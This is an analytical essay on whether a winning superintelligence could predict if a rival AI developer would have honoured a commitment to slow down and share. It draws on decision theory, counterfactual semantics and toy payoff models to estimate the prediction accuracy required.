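# Can a superintelligence predict whether a rival AI developer would keep a commitment?

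## The proposal for rival AI developers and the prediction it needs

Several companies are racing to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Racing leaves them less time to align their AI, which means making it pursue the aims its developers intend, and a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. Some proposals for slowing the race would use the superintelligence itself. The company that wins would ask its AI whether the losing company would have kept a certain commitment had it won, and would use the answer to decide whether to reward the loser. These proposals depend on how well a superintelligence could answer that question, and on whether anyone can count on the answer before the superintelligence exists.

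Tamsin Leake, co-founder and research director of the group Orthogonal, gives the clearest version of the proposal in *How LDT helps reduce the AI arms race* (2023). LDT is logical decision theory, a family of theories about rational choice.

In the example, Alice and Bob each run a large AI company. Alice would like to slow down and make sure her AI is aligned, but she worries that Bob would use the delay to finish first, and that the universe would then fill up with what he values instead of what she values. Bob has the same worry about Alice. So both race, and the chance that everyone dies ends up larger than either of them wanted.

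The heads of the real companies are in a similar position. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei added a limit, writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will pull ahead. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that any of the leading labs could in theory slow down alone at any time, but competition makes this difficult, so the labs' proposals depend on collaboration and to some extent on regulation. One of Amodei's proposals would give outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops so that they can watch what a lab does. In Leake's proposal, the winner's superintelligence does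 the checking much later, once the race is over.

Game theorists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma, and journalists have applied the name to the AI labs, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it as a situation in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

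Some invented numbers show how racing can have this structure. "Wins" here means that a developer's aligned superintelligence takes control.

| Who races | Bob wins | Alice wins | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Only Bob | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Only Alice | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Let Bob's payoff be 1 if his values get the whole universe, and 0 if Alice's values get it or if everyone dies. Racing then raises his expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.40 if Alice slows down, and from 0.10 to 0.20 if she races. Alice faces the same figures. So they both race and get 0.20 each, although they would get 0.35 each if they both slowed down.

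### Leake's procedure

Leake proposes a commitment procedure for Alice and Bob. Both slow down now, and whoever wins tells the superintelligence to serve a mixture of both developers' values instead of the winner's alone. Leake wants the mixture to be "threat-resistant", which presumably means that nobody can enlarge their share by threatening to do damage.

The weights in the mixture depend on how often each developer would have been the one to launch an aligned superintelligence, across the ways history could have gone, and on the probability that both developers follow the procedure. Leake gives no formula, but the simplest reading is that the loser's share is multiplied by that probability. Suppose Alice wins, and her superintelligence estimates that she would have come first in three out of four possible histories. Bob's values then start with a quarter of the weight. If the superintelligence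 also estimates an 80% chance that both follow the procedure, Bob's share falls to a fifth, and Alice's values get the rest.

At that moment Alice is carrying out the procedure herself, so nearly all the uncertainty behind the 80% is about Bob. Her superintelligence can investigate whether he slowed down, but it also has to judge whether he would have shared if he had won. Nobody ever observes this counterfactual compliance, because he didn't win.

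Bob gets something in the histories where Alice wins only if he is the sort of person who would have shared with her, and the same holds for Alice in the histories where Bob wins. This is supposed to give each of them a reason to slow down now and to sincerely intend to share later. Elsewhere, Leake makes the same case to people who work at AI companies, arguing that they stand to gain more from "LDT handshakes with aligned superintelligences" than from money.

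Leake expects that many developers would follow the procedure once someone explained why it is in their interest, and argues that racing, unlike defection in a prisoner's dilemma, leaves the racer with less. Whether that is right depends on how much a share of the universe is worth, which the post discusses only briefly. In the table, if both follow the procedure, there is a 70% chance that one of them wins, and Bob's values get half of the universe whichever one it is. If half a universe is worth exactly half as much to him as a whole one, his expected payoff is 0.35, the same as from slowing down without sharing. Racing alone still gives him 0.40. Sharing moves some of his payoff from the histories he wins to the histories he loses, without changing the total.

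With these numbers the procedure beats racing only if half the universe is worth more than about 57% of the whole to Bob. That could easily be so. The second billion galaxies may matter less to him than the first billion, or his values and Alice's may overlap, so that a mixture satisfies both of them fairly well. If half is worth 0.8 to him, following the procedure gives him 0.56 and racing gives him 0.40. (All of this supposes that Alice follows it too. If he expects her to race regardless, he does better by racing.)

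Some of Leake's confidence seems to come from an easier case, in which Bob may prefer Alice's utopia to death. If he values her utopia more than half as much as his own, then by the numbers in the table he should slow down regardless of what Alice does, and he doesn't need a superintelligence to judge anyone. The prediction matters for developers who care a great deal about whose values win.

Those developers also have a tempting third option. Bob could slow down and promise to share while privately intending to keep everything. If Alice's superintelligence detects the deception, he gets 0.35, from the histories he wins. If it believes him, he gets another 0.28 from the histories she wins, for a total of 0.63, which is more than the 0.56 he would get by being honest. The scheme therefore needs a judge that detects faking often enough to make honesty the better choice.

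Leake names one kind of developer whom the procedure doesn't persuade. If Alice is certain that her AI will be aligned however fast she goes, she sees no safety risk in racing, and Bob has little to offer her. A promised share of his winnings would still insure her against losing, but that matters little if she expects to outrun him. Leake answers that qualified alignment researchers keep telling her she might be wrong, and that she should be very sure before she relies on being right. This is sound advice, but the developers most inclined to race are probably the least inclined to take it. The executives who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 don't talk as if they had Alice's certainty.

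### The two claims about prediction

Leake makes two separate claims about what the winner's superintelligence can do.

Leake concedes that the superintelligence isn't omniscient, so it may overestimate or underestimate how likely the loser was to follow the procedure. But Leake says that "pretty much for sure" neither Alice nor Bob can fool it into believing that they would comply when they wouldn't. The only reason given is "Because it's superintelligent."

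These are compatible, but they differ less than they first appear to. Suppose Bob would have kept everything, and Alice's superintelligence estimates a 70% chance that he would share. Alice then gives up part of her universe to someone who would have given her nothing. It makes no difference to her whether Bob deliberately caused the mistake or merely benefited from it. It does matter to Bob beforehand, because he can plan around a mistake only if he can cause it or at least foresee it. Read charitably, then, Leake is claiming that nobody can control the errors that remain.

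It is plausible that nobody could fool a superintelligence, since people are not very good liars and it would be far cleverer than they are. But its predictions may be limited by more than its skill relative to the liar's. The proposal also needs more than a judge that can't be fooled. If a superintelligence put every rival's likelihood of sharing at 60%, nobody could fool it, but rivals would have no reason to comply. They have an incentive only if the estimate goes up when they really would share and down when they really wouldn't.

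### Why the winner's reason to share runs through the prediction

If Alice wins and her superintelligence takes control, Bob can no longer punish her for keeping everything, and he has nothing left to offer her in return for sharing. Anything she gives to his values leaves less for her own.

Slowing down, by contrast, happened in the open before anyone had won, and it left a record that Bob's superintelligence could have read if he had come first. If Bob raced and Alice's AI later penalized him for it, racing would have caused his loss in the ordinary way. Leake insists that there is "no weird acausal magic" in the proposal, and that seems fair for this first step. Sharing after a victory is harder to explain. Any benefit to Alice would come in a history where Bob won and his superintelligence judged that she would have shared. That history didn't happen, and nothing she does now can cause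 anything in it. Her choice is connected to the benefit because a good enough prediction of her would have matched what she chose.

Philosophers have argued about choices like this since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the problem as follows. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise she left it empty.

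A causal decision theorist ranks acts by what they cause. The money is already in box B or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way, so she takes both. If the predictor's 99% accuracy holds for people like her, she will leave with $11,000 on average, while people who take only box B will average $990,000.

Logical decision theorists take only box B. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* defines the family as theories that tell an agent to decide as though she determines the logical output of her decision algorithm. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is one member. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but they will agree if both are adding the same numbers. An agent who reasons this way treats her decision as settling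 both what she does and what an accurate predictor foresaw, and she prefers the case where both are "box B only".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of the theory reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrational people, and that getting rich doesn't make those people's choice rational. Some add that, before the prediction, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still irrational when the time comes to choose.

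That last point helps Leake's proposal. Alice doesn't have to accept logical decision theory to see the use of being a sharer. While the race is still on, she could bind herself, perhaps by building into her AI an instruction to share that she can't later remove. Her reason would be causal, since the binding leaves evidence for Bob's superintelligence to find. If she reasons causally and doesn't bind herself, she will no longer have a reason to share once she wins, and a competent predictor would predict that.

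Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, which is closer to Alice's situation because the payment is due after the benefit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A causal decision theorist would see no reason to pay once she reached the city, so she can't honestly promise to. The driver detects this and leaves her in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay on arrival, so she can promise honestly and gets the lift.

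Alice's case is harsher than the hitchhiker's in one respect, because the hitchhiker who pays has been rescued, whereas Alice won and never needed Bob's generosity. She would be sharing in return for generosity that she might have received in a different history. If she first takes it as given that she has won and only then compares her options, she will find no benefit in sharing, even if she believes that her choice and Bob's prediction of it are correlated. She needs to choose a policy, "share if I win", and judge it by its results across both the histories where she wins and those where she loses. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory that ranks policies in this way. Arbital calls theories "updateless" if they choose policies without first updating on what the agent has observed.

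Leake's shortest version of the winner's instruction is to maximize the winner's own values "as per LDT". On this view, a superintelligence that reasons by LDT would share without being told to, because a policy of sharing serves Alice best across all the histories. A superintelligence that reasoned causally and was told only to serve Alice would keep everything.

In the thought experiments, unlike in the proposal, the predictor's accuracy is stipulated to be 99%. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can also consult a record of the predictor's past successes, but Alice and Bob have no such record. A superintelligence could not build one by judging losers after races, because no loser goes on to win and show whether the judgment was right.

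## Specifying what has to be predicted about the rival

Before Alice's superintelligence could predict whether Bob would have followed the procedure, someone would have to decide which of Bob's acts count, which version of Bob the question is about, and how he is supposed to have won. With one set of invented but unremarkable numbers, changing these choices lowers Bob's chance of complying from 75% to 15%.

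### What Bob did and what he would have done

The procedure asks Bob to slow down and, if he wins, to share. Whether he slowed down is a question about past events, which Alice's superintelligence can investigate after the race. If his company did slow down, it bought fewer chips than it could afford, postponed training runs and moved researchers onto safety work, leaving invoices, logs and people who remember. The superintelligence could still make mistakes, because someone may have deleted files, and a company that ran out of money leaves much the same invoices as one that held back on purpose.

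Sharing is different, because a loser never had anything to share. *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* gives an example of the difficulty. A time traveller tells you that all fair coins tossed today will land tails, which he knows because he has seen the results. If you decide not to toss your coin, he can't tell you how it would have landed, because he has seen only the actual future, in which you don't toss it. A superintelligence with a perfect record of Bob's life would likewise have to infer what he would have done with the universe.

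The superintelligence multiplies two probabilities to get the chance that Bob meets both conditions. If the records make it 95% likely that he slowed down, and there is an 80% chance that he would have shared if he did, the chance of both is 76%. More archival research can move the 95% towards 0 or 100%. It may also make the 80% estimate more accurate by revealing more about Bob's character, but no document will ever settle whether he would have shared.

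### Which Bob

Alice's superintelligence has to predict what Bob would have done if he had just gained control of everything, because only then could he have given Alice anything. That never happened, and it is the situation in which Bob would have had the least reason to keep his promise. When he made the pledge, he didn't know who would win, and he stood to gain if people believed him. Now that he has lost, the superintelligence can question him, but he has every reason to say that he would have shared.

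A commenter on Leake's post found it implausible that anything Alice or Bob does before winning determines whether they will share afterwards. They can tell themselves that they intend to, but the intention belongs to the person in the race. (The commenter added that somebody else might hold power by then.)

Parfit's hitchhiker depends on this gap between the person who promises and the person who pays. In the original version, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit himself is the traveller stranded in the desert. He is "transparent", so a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He is also "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he wouldn't pay once he was home, and the driver knows it too.

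Parfit argues that the stranded driver can't get home by deciding to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. If he really can decide to pay, then he is sometimes self-denying after all. Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a person is offered money merely to intend to drink a poison, raises the same difficulty. Similarly, if Bob decides during the race to keep his commitment because that helps him at the time, his decision is useful to Alice only if he would still act on it after winning.

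The hitchhiker fits Bob well so far, because in both cases someone has to predict an act that will no longer benefit the person who performs it. But the driver has an easier job than Alice's superintelligence. In LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is the psychologist Paul Ekman, who is very good at reading facial expressions, and the price is $100 from an ATM. According to the Alignment Forum, the problem is serious even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided that the traveller values the change in his chance of survival at more than the price. Reading a face is enough in these stories because the traveller knows how he will behave in town, so the driver only has to find out whether he is lying.

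Bob probably doesn't know whether he would share the universe if he controlled it. Nobody has ever been in that position, and he may sincerely believe that he would share and be wrong. Leake's claim that nobody can fool the superintelligence covers the case where Bob lies, but if he is sincerely mistaken about himself, he would pass even a perfect lie detector. The superintelligence therefore has to predict what Bob would do more accurately than Bob can.

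Winning would also change Bob more than a drive home changes a traveller, because he would have an aligned superintelligence of his own and might well ask it whether to keep his promise. To predict what he would have done, Alice's superintelligence may have to predict what that AI, which nobody built, would have advised him.

### Paying for a history that did not happen

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), unlike in the hitchhiker story, nobody has been rescued. Omega, a being known to be completely honest, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid the $100 on tails. Paying now gets you nothing. Judged before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected gain of

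0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing has an expected gain of zero.

Alice, having won, is in the position of the person Omega asks for $100. Bob is in that person's position after the coin lands heads. Nobody asks him for anything, and he receives a payment only if he would have paid had he won. This is almost exactly counterfactual compliance. It is harder to infer from Bob's past than whether he would pay in the hitchhiker's position, because he may be scrupulous about repaying people who have helped him, but in the history where he wins, Alice hasn't helped him. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they are evidence for, both recommend against paying. Updateless decision theory recommends paying.

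Bob has an advantage over the person in Nesov's story, who hears about the game only after the toss, when it is too late to make a binding commitment. Bob can read about the procedure while the race is still on. But the payoffs are less favourable to him. Omega pays a hundred times what it asks for. If it paid only $100 on heads, a policy of paying would gain nothing on average, and Bob is in that position if he values half a universe exactly half as much as a whole one.

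The most important difference is that Nesov stipulates that Omega can "compute the counterfactual truth", while it is uncertain whether Alice's superintelligence can. Omega also has a much clearer question to answer. Its two histories differ in how a coin landed, which had nothing to do with the character of the person being judged, but Bob's conduct affects whether he wins.

The prediction also depends on what the rival is assumed to know. In the replies to *Counterfactual mugging*, one commenter invents "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Another answers that he would get the money only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega, and not if it predicted what he would do in ignorance. The same ambiguity affects Bob. Leake thinks that most developers who don't follow the procedure have never understood it. If the superintelligence imagines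 that someone explained the procedure to Bob before he won, he may count as a sharer even though he had never heard of it. That would be generous, but it would give the real Bob no reason to slow down, because the incentive works only on people who know about it. The superintelligence should therefore predict what Bob would do with the knowledge he actually had.

### Which victory

The answer to a "what if" question depends on what the speaker holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? People discussing his brutality will find the bomb the natural answer, while those discussing his choice of weapons may prefer catapults.

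Another of the encyclopedia's examples is closer to Bob's case. Your friend, who likes thrills but isn't suicidal, sits on the edge of a high roof with no net below, then steps away safely. It seems right that if your friend had jumped, the fall would have been fatal. It also seems right that if your friend had jumped, there would have been a net, because your friend would have arranged one first. The first claim keeps the past as it was up to the jump. Philosophers call the second "backtracking" because it works back from the jump to what would have led to it.

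Suppose that Bob's company was well behind Alice's, and that he slowed down as the procedure requires. If the superintelligence imagines Bob winning but keeps his past as it was, he wins by luck and then decides whether to share. If it backtracks, it will reason that a company so far behind would have won only by racing, so if Bob won, he had probably already broken the procedure.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings can differ. It involves 1,000 ways history could have gone, starting before Bob chose whether to slow down.

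| What Bob does during the race | Histories | Bob wins | Bob wins and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 800 | 20 | 15 |
| Races | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 35 |

Bob slows down in 80% of these histories, but in only 20% of the ones he wins. Of his 100 victories, he shares in 35 and follows the whole procedure in 15. If the superintelligence instead starts from the fact that he slowed down, it looks only at the 20 victories in the top row, and he shares in 15 of those, or 75%.

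The proposal needs the 75% figure. A superintelligence that used the 15% would take away most of Bob's share because of racing he didn't do. It would also give a developer who is behind almost no reason to comply, since the further behind he is, the more of his possible victories involve racing. The same problem affects the starting weights in Leake's mixture, which depend on how often each developer would have come first. Leake doesn't say whether Bob's 80 racing victories count. If they do, Bob gets a larger share for being able to win by breaking the rules.

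Even with the slowdown held fixed, Bob could have won in many different ways. Alice's most important training run might have failed, or one of Bob's researchers might have had a lucky idea. Bob might share after a win he felt he hadn't earned, but keep everything after a bitter year in which Alice hired away half his staff. Counterfactuals are generally sensitive to such details. For example, a match would have lit if you had struck it, but not if you had struck it in a room without oxygen.

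One solution is to average over the possible victories, weighting each by how likely it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of theories that do roughly this. They replace "if A had happened, C would have happened" with the chance of C given A, as it stood shortly before it became certain that A wouldn't happen. For Bob, this is his chance of sharing given that he wins, as it stood shortly before he was certain to lose.

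The encyclopedia points out that "shortly before" is hard to pin down when a chance fades gradually, and Bob's chance of winning might fade over years. If the superintelligence picks a very late date, the only victories left will be freakish ones, such as a fire that destroys every data centre but his. If it picks a date before he slowed down, it will again include the victories he could win by racing. A date soon after his company slowed down avoids both problems. In the table, he still has a 2.5% chance of winning at that point.

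### Whether there is a fact to predict

Even with the victory specified, "Bob would have shared" may be neither true nor false. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who did most to develop the standard theory of such statements, disagreed about this. On their theory, the statement is true if, among the possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) where Bob wins, he shares in those most similar to the actual world.

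Stalnaker held that no two worlds are equally close. On his view, there is a single closest world in which Bob wins, and in that world he either shares or doesn't. So either "he would have shared" or "he would not have shared" must be true, a principle known as conditional excluded middle. Lewis allowed ties, so if Bob shares in some of the closest worlds in which he wins and keeps everything in others, both statements are false.

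The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* recounts Lewis's best-known example, about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither answer seems true. Stalnaker replied that it is vague in this case which possible world is closest to the actual one. Each way of making closeness precise makes one of the answers true, but nothing determines which way is right.

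Stalnaker's supporters also use the example of a coin. Most people say there is a 50% chance that a fair coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and they would say the same about tails. The two claims can't both be true, so the chance that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities, 100%, which leaves no chance that neither is true.

In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz object to Stalnaker's principle by imagining a hundred identical coins that nobody ever flips. If the principle holds, there is a true list of how each coin would have landed if flipped, perhaps with the first coin tails and the second heads. But nothing in the world would explain the difference between them, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out what was on the list, even in principle. Todd and colleagues think the linguistic evidence for the principle is misleading.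 "I don't think that Sam is at home" sounds equivalent to "I think that Sam is not at home", yet nobody concludes that everyone must have an opinion about whether Sam is at home.

If Bob has a settled character and shares in every nearby world where he wins, Lewis and Stalnaker agree that he would have shared. They disagree if his choice would have depended on his mood that morning or on who telephoned first. Lewis would say it is neither true that he would have shared nor true that he wouldn't have, while Stalnaker would say that one of the two must be true. But *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* notes that both philosophers accept that such statements are often indeterminate. If nothing in the world settles what a wavering Bob would have done, even a superintelligence can't discover it.

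Requiring certainty would be a mistake. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that a counterfactual is true only if its outcome has the highest possible chance, given its condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that by this standard even "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false, because quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that all the air would end up outside. "Bob would have shared" would also be false of practically every human being, so a superintelligence that rewarded only the losers who met this standard would reward practically nobody.

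Leake's procedure multiplies the loser's share by the probability that he would have shared, so it doesn't need a yes-or-no prediction. If Bob was wavering, it can put the chance that he would have shared at, say, 70%, and give him 70% of the full share. It would be odd to call that estimate wrong merely because there is no further fact about which way he would have gone.

### The predicted event

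Alice's superintelligence would first estimate from the records how likely it is that Bob slowed down. It would then multiply that figure by the answer to this question:

> Take Bob and his company as they were soon after they slowed down, with the knowledge Bob had then. Consider all the ways he could still have won without speeding up again, and weight each by its probability at that time. In what proportion of them does Bob, once nobody can stop him, tell his superintelligence to give Alice's values the share the procedure prescribes, and let that instruction stand?

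If the true proportion is 70%, a superintelligence that answers 85% has overestimated Bob, and one that answers 50% has underestimated him.

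## Calculating how accurate the prediction must be

A superintelligence can give Bob a reason to comply without predicting him perfectly. It has to treat him better if he would comply than if he wouldn't, by enough to make up for what he gives up by complying. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor slightly better than a coin flip is good enough. Alice and Bob need a much better one, and if half the universe is worth exactly half as much to them as the whole, even perfect prediction may not stop them from racing.

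### The basic condition

Suppose for now that the superintelligence gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether Bob would have complied. Two numbers describe its accuracy. The hit rate, h, is the chance that it gives a favourable verdict on someone who would comply, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it gives one on someone who wouldn't. Underestimating honest people lowers h, and overestimating cheats raises f.

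Let complying cost c, and let a favourable verdict be worth R. Someone who complies can expect hR − c, and someone who doesn't can expect fR. Complying therefore pays when

(h − f)R > c.

In other words, the gap between h and f has to be larger than c/R.

In Newcomb's problem, taking only box B costs the agent the $1,000 in box A, and a favourable verdict puts $1,000,000 in box B. Taking only box B is therefore the better choice if h exceeds f by more than 0.001, assuming that the agent values every dollar equally. If the predictor has the same accuracy, A, with both kinds of people, then h = A and f = 1 − A, so the gap is 2A − 1 and A must be above 50.05%. The usual version of the problem has an accuracy of 99%, which is far above this threshold.

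Nesov's counterfactual mugging requires slightly higher accuracy. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying costs $50 on average (half of $100), and a prediction that you would pay is worth $5,000 on average (half of $10,000), so Omega's accuracy must exceed 50.5%.

The percentage of correct predictions can be a poor guide to this gap. Suppose 99 out of 100 people take only box B, and a predictor puts the million there for everybody. She is right 99% of the time, but h and f are both 1, so the occasional person who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000. Similarly, if nine in ten AI developers would comply, a superintelligence that approved all of them would be right 90% of the time but would give none of them a reason to comply.

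### A toy model of the race

The commenter who doubted that Alice or Bob can commit to sharing in advance also built a small model of the race with illustrative numbers. As before, Bob's payoff is 1 if his values get everything and 0 if they get nothing. If both developers race, everyone dies. Otherwise, one of them always ends up with an aligned superintelligence. If only one races, that developer wins 80% of the time. If neither races, each wins 50% of the time.

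Assume that Alice follows Leake's procedure, that a favourable verdict gives the loser half of the universe, and that both developers' superintelligences would have the same h and f. Suppose first that Bob values half the universe exactly half as much as the whole.

If Bob complies, he wins half the time. His superintelligence then recognises Alice as a complier with probability h and gives her half, and otherwise he keeps everything. When Alice wins, he gets half with probability h. His expected payoff is

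0.5 × [0.5h + (1 − h)] + 0.5 × 0.5h = 0.5.

The hit rate cancels out. Bob gains when Alice's superintelligence recognises him, but he loses the same amount when his own recognises her.

If Bob races, he wins 80% of the time and keeps everything. With perfect prediction, he gets nothing the other 20% of the time, so he gets 0.8 on average by racing. That is more than the 0.5 he gets by complying, so no improvement in the prediction can make complying better for him.

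This result depends heavily on the assumption that one developer can race without putting anyone in danger, which is the opposite of what worries Leake. So let s be the chance that somebody's superintelligence turns out aligned when exactly one developer races, and suppose that the racer still wins 80% of those histories. Racing then earns

s × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5f) = s(0.8 + 0.1f).

If the judge approves every racer (f = 1), racing and complying are equally good for Bob when s is 0.556. If it never approves a racer (f = 0), they are equally good when s is 0.625. Bob should slow down when s is below 0.556, even if Alice's superintelligence would reward him for racing, and he should race when s is above 0.625, even if it would always catch him. Prediction can change his best choice only when s is between these two values, a range of about seven percentage points.

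In the earlier invented example of why both developers race, a lone racer cut the chance that anyone survived from 70% to 50%. That makes s about 0.71 (50% divided by 70%), which is already too high for any predictor to help a Bob with these values.

### When half the universe is worth more than half

Prediction matters more if Bob's first few billion galaxies are worth more to him than his last few billion. A simple way to represent this is to value a share of the universe at its square root, so that half the universe is worth √0.5, or about 0.707. Let s be 0.8, so that a lone racer has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

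If Bob complies, he now expects

0.5 × [0.707h + (1 − h)] + 0.5 × 0.707h = 0.5 + 0.207h.

If he races, he expects

0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.707f) = 0.64 + 0.113f.

If the judge predicts perfectly, complying earns Bob 0.707 and racing earns him 0.64, so he should comply. If the judge predicts by tossing a coin, complying earns about 0.60 and racing about 0.70, so he should race. If the judge is equally accurate with compliers and racers, complying becomes better than racing at about 79% accuracy.

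A judge may also make errors in only one direction, and it has more room to wrongly approve racers than to wrongly reject compliers. If it approves every complier (h = 1), it can approve up to about 59% of racers and Bob will still do better by complying. If it rejects every racer (f = 0), it has to approve at least 68% of compliers, so it can wrongly reject at most 32% of them.

Underestimation does more harm than overestimation here because a verdict only affects a developer who loses. Bob loses half the time if he complies. If he races, he loses to an aligned superintelligence in only 16% of histories, because in most of the others he wins or dies. A harsh judge therefore has more chances to punish him for complying than a lenient judge has to reward him for racing.

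Bob also benefits from harshness, because he keeps the whole universe when his own superintelligence wrongly rejects Alice. This offsets some of the harm. If Bob's superintelligence judged Alice perfectly and only Alice's made mistakes about Bob, h would have to exceed 81% instead of 68%.

All these thresholds are sensitive to s. The next table keeps the square-root values and shows how accurately a judge must identify both compliers and racers before complying beats racing.

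| Chance that anyone survives if one developer races (s) | Accuracy needed to deter racing |
|---|---|
| 60% | Racing loses even if the judge tosses a coin |
| 70% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 85% | 92% |
| 90% | Even perfect prediction fails |

Nobody in the real race knows s to within five percentage points, yet the required accuracy rises from 79% to 92% when s rises from 80% to 85%. Once s passes about 88%, even perfect prediction isn't enough. Leake allows an exception for a developer who is sure that her AI will be aligned however fast she goes, but in this model the exception also covers a developer who would go ahead despite a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

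### Deterring a developer who slows down but would not share

The records would probably expose most racers, but not fakers, who slow down and promise to share while planning to keep everything. The false-alarm rate may therefore be much higher for fakers than for racers, so the two need separate calculations.

A faker takes no extra risk with everyone's lives, so s drops out. With the square-root values, he gets the whole universe when he wins and half of it when he loses and fools the judge:

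0.5 + 0.5 × 0.707f = 0.5 + 0.354f.

Honest compliance earns 0.5 + 0.207h, as before. It is the better choice if h is more than about 1.71 times f. A judge that is equally accurate with honest developers and fakers has to be right about 63% of the time.

The test now uses a ratio instead of a difference because an honest Bob gives something up only when his superintelligence gives Alice a favourable verdict. If it rejects her, he keeps everything, just as a faker would. Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position because she pays the driver only if he picks her up.

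Suppose the records expose every racer, and s is 0.8. To deter both racing and faking, the judge has to approve more than 68% of honest developers, and the share of fakers it approves has to be less than 59% of the share of honest developers it approves. For example, if it approves 90% of honest developers, it can approve 52% of fakers and still deter both. That is a surprisingly low standard for a superintelligence, although how close anyone can get to it has to be measured.

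The standard becomes impossible to meet if half the universe is worth only half as much to Bob as the whole. Complying then earns him 0.5 and faking earns him 0.5 + 0.25f, so he does better by faking if he has any chance of fooling the judge. If he has no chance, the two options are worth the same to him, and he has no positive reason to be honest.

### Bias and sensitivity

Leake's procedure scales the loser's share to an estimated probability instead of using a yes-or-no verdict, which changes how much each kind of error matters.

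Suppose that Bob did slow down, so that the only uncertainty is about whether he would have shared, and that his full share is half the universe. A simple way to describe an imperfect judge is

estimate = bias + sensitivity × true probability.

If Bob's true probability of sharing rises from 0 to 1, the estimate of it rises by the sensitivity, and Bob's share rises by half of that. The bias is the same before and after, so it does not affect the increase. Four judges illustrate this.

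| Judge | Estimate if Bob would share | Estimate if he would not | Gain from being a sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately informative | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| The same, but 20 points more generous | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| The same, but 20 points harsher | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Uninformative | 60% | 60% | None |

Being a sharer adds a fifth of the universe to Bob's share under each of the first three judges, and nothing under the last. The last judge might still look reliable, because if 60% of all rivals would share, its estimates are calibrated, meaning they are right on average.

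So the errors that Leake concedes do little damage to the incentive if they are about the same whatever the rival is like. The incentive fails when the superintelligence can't tell honest rivals from dishonest ones, which could happen simply because both left it the same evidence.

A constant bias can still do harm. An estimate can't go above 100%, so if a judge adds 30 percentage points to everyone's estimate, Bob has no reason to become more reliable once his true probability reaches 70%. And if Bob wins and his own superintelligence is too lenient with Alice, he gives away more than he should, which increases what he loses by sharing instead of faking.

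A bigger complication is that the table treats every slice of the universe as equally valuable. If the value of a share is instead the square root of its size, scaling the shares still leaves suspected fakers fairly well off. A faker whom the judge considers only 10% likely to share would get 5% of the universe, which is worth √0.05, or about 0.22, to him. That is nearly a third of the value he would get from half the universe.

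It also reverses the earlier finding about which errors do more harm. Let e be the estimate that each superintelligence gives to a developer who complies. Complying then earns

0.5 × √(1 − e/2) + 0.5 × √(e/2),

where the first term is what Bob keeps after giving Alice her share and the second is what he gets from her. With s at 0.8, racing earns 0.64 plus 0.16 × √(e′/2), where e′ is the estimate for a racer.

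If the judge gives racers an estimate of zero, complying is the better choice as long as compliers get an estimate above about 23%. If it gives compliers 100%, complying is the better choice only if racers get less than about 35% and fakers less than about 34%. So the judge can be very suspicious of honest developers without driving them to race, but it can't trust dishonest ones much. With yes-or-no verdicts, suspicion was the more dangerous error, because an honest developer who got an unfavourable verdict received nothing.

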